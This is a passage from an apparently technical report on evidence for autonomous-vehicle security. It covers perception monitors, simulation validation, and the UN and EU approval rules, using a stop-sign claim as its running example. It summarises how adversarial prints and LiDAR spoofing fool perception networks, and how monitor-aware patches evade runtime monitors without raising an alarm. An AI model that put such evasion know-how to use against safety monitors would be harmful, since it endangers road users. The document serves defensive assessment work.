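In adaptive attacks on PhyScout, Xu and colleagues had to shift more than 62 percent of the points in a recorded traffic light scene before the monitor calculated a wrong position. Small patches designed to increase the mismatch had almost no effect. This suggests that provoking a position alarm with a sticker would be difficult, although the researchers changed recorded data and did not print anything.

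A developer can give attackers less reason to provoke stops by choosing a milder response, such as slowing to 30 km/h until a second source confirms the sign. The safety case also needs a separate limit on provoked stops. Without one, a car could meet the stop-sign claim by stopping at every junction, and an attacker could stop it almost anywhere with a piece of cardboard.

### Evidence an assessor would need

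Evidence for a monitor has to cover adaptive attacks, delay, false alarms in normal driving, the fallback and the monitor's independence from the function it checks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, including one for monitors, which has a separate part on recovery actions. They also ask developers to list *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not be supported. For the stop-sign claim, one defeater would be that the monitor uses the same camera as the sign recogniser.

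The adaptive testers should attack the monitor and the recognition network together. In tests by Man and colleagues, the large patch made by attackers who didn't know about the monitor fooled the detector in 93 percent of cases, but the monitor caught all of them. The patch made by attackers who knew about the monitor fooled the detector in only 88 percent of cases, but about 13 percent of all attempts succeeded without an alarm. Testers who chose the patch with the highest success rate against the detector would have missed the one that could evade the monitor. Testers should also try to trigger alarms.

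*AD²* suggests that adaptive attacks on detectors may require too much computation to be practical against real-time systems. This limit matters little for printed attacks, because the attacker can spend weeks computing the pattern before putting it up. The paper also notes that many monitors need boxes or class scores, which end-to-end driving models do not provide. A developer who switches to such a model may therefore be unable to keep using the monitor or rely on the evidence for it.

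Tests should measure a monitor's delay on the car's own computer and in the worst case. CARLO takes 8.5 milliseconds per car on average, but about 100 milliseconds when it is unclear whether the car is real. Ten unclear cases could take a second if the computer checked them one after another, and an attacker might be able to create such a scene.

The developer needs about 3,000 hours of normal driving without a false alarm to show, at 95 percent confidence, that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours. Instead of driving new hours, the developer can run the monitor on old recordings from the same sensors, which should include roadworks, bad weather and unusual vehicles. Recordings are not enough to test the fallback, because the car has to brake or change lanes. For that, the developer can trigger alarms artificially on a test track, at different speeds and distances, and observe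 what the car does.

Plausibility monitors are often weakest in their independence from the system they check. Sun and colleagues traced CARLO's remaining misses to inaccurate boxes from the detector it was checking. PercepGuard also relies on the detector's boxes, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PhyScout's single camera is a single point of failure. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with a second model that outlines objects in the same image. The comparison can expose an attack that fools only one model, but a print designed to fool both could cause both to fail at once.

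The testers have to measure how often the monitor fails to catch the misreadings that the most effective print causes. As with two cameras, the developer cannot simply multiply the network's failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate.

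## Simulation studies

In a driving simulator, developers can let a car run a stop sign into crossing traffic thousands of times to see what happens, which they can't do on a track. How much the results reveal about the real car depends on where the attack enters the simulation, because everything before that point is an assumption.

### Where the attack enters

The most complete method is to put the attacker's pattern on an object in a rendered scene, such as a stop sign. A graphics engine draws the object from the car's changing viewpoint, and the car's own recognition network processes the images. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues dressed simulated pedestrians in such patterns. Such a run covers recognition, tracking, planning and braking, but the images do not pass through a real lens or sensor chip. Printed colours, glare and automatic exposure are only as realistic as the engine's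 model of them. Reflective film that lights up in headlights will have no effect in an engine that treats every surface as matt. The network may also respond differently to rendered images than to photographs, which can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

For attacks on LiDAR, radar or satellite positioning, testers often model the disturbed signal by adding false points to a LiDAR scan, deleting true ones or shifting the estimated position. They must assume what the attacker's device can do. Sato and colleagues based their assumptions on bench measurements, which is better than guessing, but such measurements can become outdated. For example, a model of the Hesai XT32 based on the first removal attack would have badly underestimated the improved attack a year later. These simulations also usually leave out the difficulty of aiming at a moving car and any filtering inside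 the sensor.

Testers can also inject errors directly into the list of objects that the planner receives, for example by deleting a sign or moving a pedestrian half a metre. The runs are fast because they need no images, and the planner can be the same software as in the car. But the runs don't show whether any physical attack could cause those errors. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this in their stop-sign simulations by deleting detections at rates they had measured with printed signs.

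Developers can add some real hardware to a simulation. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the car's computer runs its final software while a simulator supplies the inputs. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car drives on a track or test bed in partly virtual surroundings. A test in which the car brakes for a virtual stop sign provides good evidence about its brakes and tyres, but no evidence about whether its camera can read a real sign with a sticker on it.

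### Near-perfect perception followed by a collision

Wang and colleagues showed that an attack can make a detector miss a sign most of the time without causing a violation. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the opposite by finding errors in the object list that barely lower a perception score but cause a collision in CARLA.

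The simulations tested two planners. One optimises the car's path and had to overtake a stationary vehicle despite oncoming traffic, turn left across traffic and turn right at a junction. The other follows a given path and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. It had to follow a car at constant speed and then a car that overtook a stationary vehicle. A tracker dropped a vehicle only after it had gone undetected for one second.

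The team first made the system robust to ordinary errors. They trained a small model to imitate the mistakes that BEVFusion, the camera-LiDAR detector, makes on the nuScenes dataset. They then chose the system's settings so that 100 random samples from this model caused no collision in any scene. A hundred samples without a collision rule out only collision rates above 3 percent, and even that limit may be optimistic because the team used this test to choose the settings.

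The search for harmful errors had three steps:

1. Hide one vehicle at a time for the whole run, to find out whose absence causes a collision.
2. Shorten the period in which that vehicle is hidden until it is only just long enough to cause the collision.
3. Restore some of the missing detections at random and add small errors in position and orientation. Keep a change if the perception score rises and the collision still happens.

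One of the scores, NDS-t, combines a standard measure of detection quality with a penalty for the longest unbroken run of misses. A perfect object list scores 1. The search for errors with the highest NDS-t gave these results, all of which ended in a collision:

| Scene | Missed detections after step 2 | Missed detections after step 3 | Mean position error | NDS-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
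| Following an overtaking car | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

In the left turn, the planner's input was missing one of 384 detections and was off by 12 centimetres on average, yet the car crashed. These averages don't show that the errors were concentrated in the moments when the car was close to the other vehicle. Vehicles not involved in the collision generally had almost no errors. Most of the attacks scored higher than 99 percent of BEVFusion's own results on held-out recordings, so a developer who judged perception by its score alone would have had no reason to reject them.

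The study does not show that an attacker could cause these crashes. The search edited the list frame by frame with perfect timing, which no sticker or laser has been shown to do. When the researchers randomly changed the errors, the share of runs ending in a collision fell quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. A print whose effect varies with light and distance would therefore be unlikely to reproduce one particular pattern of errors. But there may be many harmful patterns, and Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate their total probability.

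The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, which the team had computed once in CARLA, so they could not brake or swerve in response. Only the car under test changed its plans. The paper calls this "open-loop" simulation. It reports very little difference from closed-loop runs, in which other vehicles react, because the scenes involved little interaction. The difference would probably be larger at a busy junction.

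For the stop-sign claim, the same kind of search could test the sub-claim that the planner brakes whenever the camera system or the map reports a sign. The developer would look for the smallest error in the sign's reported distance, or the shortest gap in its detection, that makes the car drive through the junction. The camera testers would then try to cause that error or gap with a print. This would give them a more useful target than a low detection rate averaged over the whole approach.

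### Simulated and physical results compared

Several of the attacks described earlier had both simulated and physical tests, but the two kinds of test measured different things. DiffSign's road tests counted false signs on the cars' displays, and only its simulation measured braking. For the deformed traffic cone by Cao and colleagues, the simulation counted collisions and the laboratory test counted missed detections. Neither pair of results can show how accurate the simulator was.

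Pavlitska and colleagues made a closer comparison, although without a driving simulator. Their digital tests predicted the effect of printed stop signs well for one network but badly for another trained on the same images, so agreement for one network is weak evidence of agreement for another. Tests with rendered signs could mislead a developer in the same way, because those signs also reach the network without being printed or photographed.

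*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares virtual and physical self-driving cars more fully. It first compares ordinary driving, using measures such as the car's position in the lane, and then tests whether corrupted or adversarial inputs that make the virtual car fail have the same effect on the physical one. A simulator that reproduces ordinary driving accurately may still not reproduce the physical car's reaction to an adversarial patch. The study estimates the real car's lateral position from camera images, so it has to establish how accurate those estimates are before attributing any difference to the simulator.

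Neural rendering can produce images that look more like photographs than a graphics engine's output does, which may reduce the difference in appearance between simulated and real streets. A network reconstructs a street from recorded drives and produces new views of it, and a tester can insert an altered sign into these views. But a patch works through details that people hardly notice, and a renderer trained to produce convincing streets may blur or invent those details. Developers would still have to validate the renderer with printed patches.

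### The EU's credibility assessment

A manufacturer has to show that a simulation is credible if it is to count as evidence for *type approval*, the official permission to sell a vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the credibility requirements for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended that regulation but left these requirements unchanged.

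The manufacturer first describes all the tools, the test's objective and how the results will support approval. How thoroughly a tool's credibility needs to be assessed depends on the possible consequences for human safety and on how much its results influence the driving system, and some tools need no assessment.

The manufacturer then has to justify the simulation tool's assumptions, show how they limit the tool, and explain why the permitted difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for the test's objective. A rendering engine that models only matt surfaces might be acceptable for testing paper stickers in daylight, but not for testing reflective film at night.

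*Verification* checks whether the software correctly computes the model its designers intended. The manufacturer looks for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and runs a sensitivity analysis to find which parameters most affect the result. For a simulated patch, one such parameter might be the camera's exposure, which the developer would then have to measure carefully on the real car.

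*Validation* compares the simulation with the real world. The regulation's examples of suitable measures include the detection rate, the car's speed over time and when braking begins. The comparison may cover a single sensor model or the integrated system. The manufacturer selects the scenarios, which must cover the vehicle's operating conditions as far as possible, and sets the threshold for agreement. The approval authority examines the documents and may carry out physical tests.

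Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculates how it affects the results. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. The regulation distinguishes random variation from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce only the latter. In attack tests, most of the uncertainty probably comes from lack of knowledge, because better attackers may find designs that nobody has simulated.

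This part of the regulation does not mention attacks, so a manufacturer could validate a camera model with clean signs, comply with the wording and then use the model to simulate stickers. The regulation expects the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the tool to perform the same way outside them. That is plausible for a slightly wetter road but not for an adversarial print, which an attacker has optimised to exploit details that matter little in ordinary images. However, the assessment must also define the "envelope" in which the tool can be used. An assessor could reasonably exclude simulated attacks from it until the manufacturer has compared some of them with physical tests.

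### Simulation in the UN rules of 2026

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also require credible testing, including in validated virtual environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of an earlier draft, explains that manufacturers must understand their simulation tools well enough to know the limits of the results. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

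GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes guidance, still in draft in mid-2026, that also covers the credibility of simulation. Neither account mentions validation under attack, although a summary can leave out a requirement that is in the legal text.

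### A prediction of 2 percent and three failures in 20 runs

Suppose a simulator predicts that a certain print makes the car miss a stop sign on 2 percent of approaches. That already exceeds the claim's limit of 1 percent, but the developer wants to use the simulator to choose a repair and needs to know whether the predictions are accurate. The testers put the print on a real sign and drive the car towards it 20 times under the simulated conditions, and the car fails to stop three times.

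The observed failure rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 38 percent, which excludes the predicted 2 percent. If the prediction were correct, three or more failures in 20 runs would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The developer has therefore not validated the tool for this attack and should not use it to claim that a repair works.

More simulated runs would not help, because they would only measure the simulator's behaviour more precisely. If the 2 percent came from 100,000 runs, for example, its confidence interval would be about 1.9 to 2.1 percent.

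A prediction inside the interval would have been weak support for the tool. With two failures in 20 runs, the interval is about 1 to 32 percent, so the tool would have passed, but so would one that predicted 30 percent. If the print really worked on 10 percent of approaches, five times the predicted rate, the tool would still pass about 68 percent of the time, because the testers would see two failures or fewer. With 100 runs, the tool would pass only about 6 percent of the time.

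When failure rates are low, validating the simulator can take more driving than testing the claim directly. If the simulator predicts a failure rate of 0.5 percent after the repair, measuring the real rate to within half a percentage point would take about 760 runs. Without any simulation, 299 runs with no failure would support the stop-sign claim for this print.

The developer can learn more from each run by comparing a continuous quantity in simulation and on the track, such as the distance at which the camera system first recognises the altered sign. Suppose the simulator predicts an average of 38 metres, and 20 track runs give an average of 31 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The 95 percent interval for the real average is about 29 to 33 metres, so 20 runs are enough to show that the simulator is too optimistic. The later recognition may also explain why the car fails more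 often than predicted. Even if the simulator predicted the average correctly, it would also have to reproduce the approaches with the latest recognition, because those are where the failures occur.

The developer may then adjust the simulator until it matches the 20 runs. A second comparison needs new runs, preferably with a different print, because a simulator fitted to the first 20 will match them even if it is wrong about the next attack.

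### Searching in the simulator and confirming on the track

Simulation is most useful for searching through many conditions. Driving 299 times in each of the 1,024 combinations of light, speed and other factors would take almost three years on a track. If a simulated approach takes 30 seconds to compute, 100 computers can finish all the runs in about 26 hours. However, repetition is useful only if something varies between runs. A deterministic simulator gives the same result all 299 times under the same conditions, so those runs count as one.

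Simulation is also well suited to studying what happens after a perception error. A developer can test whether a missed sign leads to a collision with crossing traffic, or whether a false alarm that stops the car in a motorway lane causes a rear-end crash. The simulator can run the vehicle's real planning software, so a failure to brake for a correctly reported sign is a real defect, provided the simulator supplied valid inputs.

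Simulation alone cannot show that a new print or laser attack fails against the car, because the result depends on a model that replaces part of the real system. A simulated success is not conclusive either, but testers can check it with a few drives, so they should take the most damaging simulated combinations to the track first.

Testers should also drive a random sample of the combinations that the simulator rated as safe. Driving only the predicted failures can reveal the simulator's false alarms but not the failures it misses. Suppose the car reliably fails in 1 of 10 supposedly safe combinations. One drive in each of 29 randomly chosen combinations would then have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one of these errors.

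## Process evidence and product evidence in vehicle cybersecurity approval

Test drives, mathematical proofs and simulations are *product evidence*, or evidence about the vehicle itself. Approval authorities also examine *process evidence*, such as audits and risk-assessment procedures, which shows how the developer works. A company can follow excellent procedures and still sell a car that fails to stop at a stop sign that has a sticker on it, so process evidence alone cannot show that a car withstands this attack. Process evidence still matters because a test result describes only one version of the car, and the car has to be kept safe for years afterwards.

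UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires both process evidence and product evidence. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) contains the text as amended up to January 2025.

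### A certificate for the company and an approval for the car

The authority first examines the manufacturer's *cybersecurity management system*, the company's processes and responsibilities for handling security risks, such as identifying them, testing vehicles and watching for new attacks. The system must cover development, production and the period after production, until no vehicle of the type is in use. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate for at most three years, which it can withdraw early. A manufacturer that loses the certificate may also lose approval for the vehicle types that depend on it.

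The manufacturer then applies for approval of a vehicle type. The authority, or a *technical service* it designates to carry out assessments and tests, checks the documents. These must show that the manufacturer has assessed the risks, built in countermeasures and recorded its test results.

The authority or the technical service also has to test a vehicle, but only to check that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The testers check a sample, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. Suppose the documents describe a monitor that raises an alarm when the map contains a stop sign and the camera reports none. The testers could hang a sheet over a sign, drive towards it and wait for the alarm. If the alarm goes off, they know that the monitor exists and can detect a covered sign. They still know very little about how the vehicle would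 respond to a print that an attacker has optimised against the camera.

The manufacturer is mainly responsible for showing that the measures are effective. Paragraph 7.3.6 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval, and the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done it. The regulation does not define "sufficient" and sets no maximum attack success rate, required number of runs or minimum skill for testers. One manufacturer might submit 299 drives with the most effective printed pattern its testers could find, while another might submit three drives with a pattern from an old paper. The authority would use its own criteria to decide whether to approve the second.

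### Does the regulation cover an altered sign?

All of this matters for the stop-sign claim only if an altered sign is within the regulation's scope. Paragraph 2.2 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A stop sign has no such components. Annex 5, a list of threats that every manufacturer must consider, does not mention altered signs or projected images either. Three entries come close:

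| Entry in Annex 5 | Threat | Listed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | False messages, including satellite-positioning messages | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| 16.3 | Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls for systems with remote access |
| 32.1 | Manipulated sensor information, such as a magnet held to a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

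On a narrow reading, all three entries cover only interference with the vehicle's electronics or communications. The countermeasures support this reading, because none of them would help against a sticker. A camera cannot check a digital signature on a piece of metal, and someone using a sticker does not need access to the car. Entry 16.3 is also ambiguous, because "short range wireless" may describe the sensors as well as the systems. If it does, the entry would cover a tyre-pressure sensor that reports by radio, but not a camera.

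The broad reading relies on the regulation's other definitions. A threat is any "potential cause of an unwanted incident", and a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. A recognition network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a sticker has such a weakness, and it runs on an electronic component. The magnet in entry 32.1 is a good precedent because it gives the sensor something false to measure without altering the electronics, as a sticker does to a camera. Annex 5 also suggests comparing data from different sources, which is close to sensor fusion, as a countermeasure to "data manipulation attacks on sensors". Paragraph 7.3.3 requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk", and paragraph 7.3.4 requires them to find another suitable countermeasure where the listed one is not enough.

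The broad reading seems better, because it is hard to explain why the magnet would count and the sticker would not. But its supporters have to argue for it, whereas the list names false satellite signals. An authority can refuse approval because a manufacturer left those signals out of its risk assessment, but to refuse approval for leaving out altered signs, it would first have to establish that they are a relevant risk. Laser attacks on LiDAR are probably somewhere in between, since entry 16.3 mentions interference with sensors and the laser at least sends a signal into one.

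### The argument over the spoofing examples

The examples in Annex 5 have more influence than their status suggests. Entry 4.1 used to refer to messages between vehicles driving in a platoon and to the 802.11p radio standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2022). A UN working group on cybersecurity proposed replacing both because the name of the radio standard was out of date and platooning was a niche use (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). The new examples are messages in which vehicles announce their presence or coordinate manoeuvres. The change passed by 35 votes to none in June 2023 and took effect in January 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs).

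SAE International objected to satellite positioning as an example, but it stayed in the list. The listed countermeasure is to verify that messages are authentic. At a meeting in January 2023, SAE's expert said that cryptographic authentication of satellite signals might be a good solution but should not be in the annex until it was widely deployed. The British expert replied that the regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said that an example could become a requirement in practice and that this had already happened to one supplier (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the exchange).

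Customers who treat the listed examples as requirements probably pay less attention to unlisted threats. A camera supplier may get detailed questions about message authentication and none about stickers. Adding a line on altered signs and projected images to Annex 5 would make clear that these attacks are in scope. The UK proposed a similar extension in April 2026, to cover risks from companies that operate automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

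A wider proposal also aims to clarify the scope of the regulation. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft in September 2026, and the vote is due in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026)). Proposals from earlier in the year dealt with converted vehicles and added equipment that poses a negligible security risk, so the draft is unlikely to settle the question of stickers.

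### How Italy scores a manufacturer

Italy has published its approval criteria in unusual detail. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), from Italy's transport ministry (the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili), contains the checklists, scoring rules and time limits that the ministry adopted in July 2022. The ministry said it would review them in light of experience, so a manufacturer applying today should ask for the current version.

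Assessors give each item on a checklist 2 points if the measure exists and works, 1 if it is incomplete, undocumented or works only occasionally, and 0 if it is absent. A vehicle type passes if its average is at least 1.7 and no item scores 0. The management system has the same pass mark, but an average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrections and a second audit instead of a failure.

The vehicle checklist has eight items, one of which is the manufacturer's own testing. Passing requires an average of 1.7, which takes 14 of the 16 points, so a manufacturer can score 1 on two items, including testing, and still pass. A car can therefore pass the checklist even if the assessors consider its security tests incomplete, as long as the tests that the technical service repeats turn out well.

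For the testing item, the manufacturer can submit this evidence:

- what it tested and why, including what would have counted as success
- which method it used and why, with notes on the extent of the work
- who did the tests and why, and how qualified they were
- confirmation that the outcome was successful

The list comes from a UN document on interpreting the regulation, so its influence extends beyond Italy. The first three points cover much of what a reader needs to judge a resilience test. The last point is too weak because it requires only confirmation of a successful outcome. A developer could truthfully confirm that after trying 40 printed attacks, fixing the car after the first 39 succeeded and then passing with the fortieth, so an assessor should ask for all 40 results.

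The technical service then chooses some of the physical tests and has them repeated under its supervision, at the manufacturer's site or in an accredited laboratory. It has at most two days for this, out of 17 for the whole approval. Two eight-hour days allow 192 drives towards a sign at five minutes each. If the testers used all of them on one print and the car always stopped, they could rule out failure rates above about 1.5 percent, which is not enough to support the 1 percent in the stop-sign claim. They also have to check radio links, software updates and much else in those two days.

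Two days might be enough to repeat the most revealing test, if the testers know which one it is. They choose it using the manufacturer's risk analysis and earlier test results. Neither includes risks that the manufacturer has overlooked, and repeating a test cannot reveal an attack that the original left out. The cybersecurity expert on the team needs an engineering or architecture degree, five years at a technical service, good knowledge of the regulation and the relevant standards, and a course of at least 40 hours. The ministry does not require experience with machine learning. Outside experts normally assist with the tests, and for altered signs the result would depend heavily on which experts take part.

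The management system is assessed on points, but the criteria are still strict about reasoning. A manufacturer fails the item on testing processes if it accepts vendors' claims without checking them, or assumes its vehicles are secure because "there have been no known problems to date".

The audit form also awards an extra point if an outside company did the tests. The form has 14 items, so the point raises the average by about 0.07. A total of 23 points (an average of 1.64) leads to a second audit and 24 is a pass, so the extra point can decide the result. Independence deserves some credit, but the point does not depend on how good the outside company was or who chose the attacks.

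### Criteria elsewhere

Other authorities have published less. VCA calls the regulation "audit based" and says its staff assess the management system and interview people at the manufacturer. The Dutch authority, RDW (2025), has had rules since May 2025 for the technical services that carry out these assessments, but sends the detailed requirements only on request.

Before granting its first approval, each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a secure database, where other authorities can comment on them. If they cannot agree, a UN working party has to settle on a common interpretation. This process may gradually bring the criteria closer together, but outsiders cannot use the database to find out how many drives an approval is based on. The official approval form gives only the number and date of the test report, not the results.

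China relies more on prescribed tests of the vehicle. Its mandatory standard GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, also requires a management system, but it adds technical requirements, with matching test methods, for external connections, communications, software updates and data. Prescribed methods make it easier to compare two manufacturers and harder to pass with good paperwork alone. None of the four areas covers whether a camera reads a sign correctly or a LiDAR detects a pedestrian, so a car could pass every test and still misread an altered stop sign.

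### Work products

Manufacturers often organise their evidence around the *work products* of ISO/SAE 21434, the documents that this engineering standard requires as the result of each step. UN Regulation 155 does not make the standard compulsory, but VCA says that the two match closely, and the Italian checklist for vehicle types names work products that can serve as evidence for five of its eight items. For the stop-sign claim, the main ones might look like this:

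| Work product | Possible content for the stop-sign claim |
|---|---|
| Threat analysis and risk assessment | Someone puts a print on a stop sign, and the car drives into the junction |
| Cybersecurity goals | The car stops despite printed material on or near the sign |
| Cybersecurity concept | A second camera and a map check, with reasons why they should be enough |
| Integration and verification report | Tests showing that the cameras and the map check work together as specified |
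| Validation report | Test drives with the complete car and the most effective known print |
| Vulnerability analysis | What a newly published attack would do to this car |

Each document follows from the one before, so an assessor can trace the claim through them. If the threat analysis mentions altered signs but the validation report contains no test drive towards one, the gap is obvious. If the threat analysis omits altered signs, the later documents can all be consistent and complete but contain nothing about the claim. Auditors can easily miss this because they usually begin with the documents they have.

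The work products also contain both process and product evidence. A threat analysis mostly shows how carefully the manufacturer thought about attackers, whereas a validation report can contain measurements of the car. Conforming to the standard does not guarantee the quality of either document. A validation report can conform whether it covers three drives or 299, and analysts who overestimate the effort an attack takes may leave it out of the test plan.

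### Good procedures or good test results

Suppose manufacturer A gets full marks in its audit but has tested its car only with a few old stickers. Manufacturer B has untidy procedures, but skilled outside testers have driven its car 299 times towards the most effective print they could design, and it stopped every time. B has far better evidence for the stop-sign claim on the day of approval, since A's audit does not measure how often its car would miss that sign.

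Two years later, B has released five software updates, including a new recognition network, and nobody has repeated the drives, so its 299 successes came from a version of the car that it no longer sells. Manufacturer A has read about a new attack, printed the pattern and tested it. The car missed the sign, so A repaired the software. A's audit was poor evidence about the original car but turned out to be a fairly good guide to what the company would do next.

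Product evidence can go out of date even if the car stays the same. When the improved removal attack defeated the Hesai XT32 LiDAR, a three-year certificate issued at the time of the first test would still have been valid. The sensor's good result in that test did not show that it could withstand the new attack. Its users needed a requirement to monitor new attacks and respond to them.

The strongest argument for the regulation's emphasis on process is that no authority can test against an attack that nobody has invented. But it can require the manufacturer to look out for such attacks and to deal with serious ones "within a reasonable timeframe". Manufacturers must also report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that their countermeasures still work.

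But a well-written monitoring procedure does not show an auditor that the monitoring works in practice. The Italian criteria mention exercises as a way to show that response procedures work, and a real case would be better evidence. The auditor could pick a published attack on traffic-sign recognition and ask when the company learned of it, who tested it on the car, what happened and when customers received a repair. If nobody at the company has heard of the attack, the monitoring has missed it, which the auditor could not have learned from the written procedure.

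Records of this kind also provide an estimate of how long a car is vulnerable to published attacks each year. Suppose two new attacks that work on the car are published each year, and the manufacturer takes 120 days to fix each one. If the two periods do not overlap, the car is vulnerable for 240 days a year, or about two thirds of the time. A manufacturer that takes 15 days reduces this to 30 days. For a car that will be on the road for 15 years, this difference may well matter more than whether its failure rate at approval was 1 percent or 2 percent.

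Process evidence is most persuasive when the process keeps producing new product evidence. For the stop-sign claim, the evidence would be a rule that every new recognition network must pass a new series of test drives, together with the results of the last few series. UN Regulation 155 partly provides for this. A manufacturer must notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's performance "with respect to cybersecurity", and the authority can then demand another test report. However, a manufacturer that reads the regulation narrowly may regard a retrained recognition network as an ordinary improvement and not notify the authority.

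At present, one country's authority can certify the management system and another's can approve the car, so the people who judge the test results may never have met the people who produced them. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority should do both, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The UK had earlier submitted a comment warning of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities, and the working group was still reviewing the arrangements in September. A single authority could compare what a manufacturer promised in its audit with what it did for a particular car, which would make it much harder for a manufacturer to pass if it didn't follow its own procedures.

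## What safety assessors ask for and accept

UN Regulation 155 leaves each authority to judge how much security testing is enough, so a developer with test drives, certificates and simulations cannot be sure which of them will count. A rule may require a particular kind of evidence for vehicle approval, or official guidance may name it but leave the choice to the manufacturer. An assessor may have accepted it in a published assessment. Developers and researchers may also offer it without any public sign that an assessor has relied on it.

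Outsiders can rarely tell what evidence assessors have accepted, because manufacturers and authorities keep most assessment reports confidential. Several authorities may already have accepted evidence that looks untried, and developers may advertise evidence that no authority has accepted.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

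Both rules apply from Level 3 of the usual automation scale upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A Level 3 car drives itself in some situations, and the person in the driving seat takes over when prompted. Driver assistance is outside the rules' scope, so they would not cover a car that brakes for stop signs while its driver remains responsible. Most of the production cars in the printed-sign tests probably work this way.

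Manufacturers must run a safety management system, which auditors examine, and submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and drives on public roads. They must also show that these tests are credible. Once the vehicles are on sale, manufacturers must monitor them and report serious occurrences. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). Developers therefore have little opportunity to tune a car to a known test, but there is also no automatic requirement for authorities to test every car with the same altered stop sign.

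The required level of safety is at least that of a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would nearly always stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it, so a car that drives through because of the sticker does worse in that situation. A manufacturer could reply that the comparison applies to driving as a whole, and that a car which is never tired or drunk makes up for failures in rare attacks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a proposed clarification calls the human driver a "general concept" and that manufacturers would be expected to explain how they apply it, so an assessor could accept either argument.

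### When the rules take effect

The United Nations (2026) sent member countries formal notice of Regulation 185 on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one fifth do, the regulation enters into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027. Some early reports, including one by Connected Automated Driving, had instead expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption.

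Global Technical Regulation 26 binds manufacturers only in countries that have made it national law. China is preparing a national regulation based on the draft that adds provisions and more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to consider how the draft might relate to future US action.

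The guidance on interpreting the rules is still a draft. The forum will discuss it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A manufacturer could therefore apply for approval under Regulation 185 before the guidance is final.

### Deliberate interference in the UN rules

The UK drafted provisions on cybersecurity and software updates for the new rules in October 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Public summaries of the rules and the draft guidance describe safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring in some detail but do not mention cybersecurity requirements or deliberate interference with sensors. The legal text may contain a clause on them, but assessors will probably still ask about attacks mainly under Regulation 155.

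One guidance proposal covers attacks after a car has gone on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a change to the list of security incidents that manufacturers should report. The earlier draft listed a compromised safety-relevant control unit (one of the car's computers). The proposal replaces this with any cybersecurity threat to such a unit, to be reported in line with Regulation 155 where that regulation applies. This is broader, because a threat can exist before anyone has broken in. But a sticker on a sign does not obviously threaten a control unit, so a manufacturer could argue that it need not report a pattern its cars misread until the misreading leads to a collision or another reportable occurrence.

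Authorities will also run their own confirmatory tests. According to a proposal for the guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the assessor can use the claims in the safety case to help choose scenarios. The tests may be virtual, if the simulator is suitable, and may go beyond the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. An assessor who finds the stop-sign claim in a safety case would therefore have good reason to test it. If the manufacturer claims only that the car "obeys traffic signs", the assessor would have to think of the sticker unprompted.

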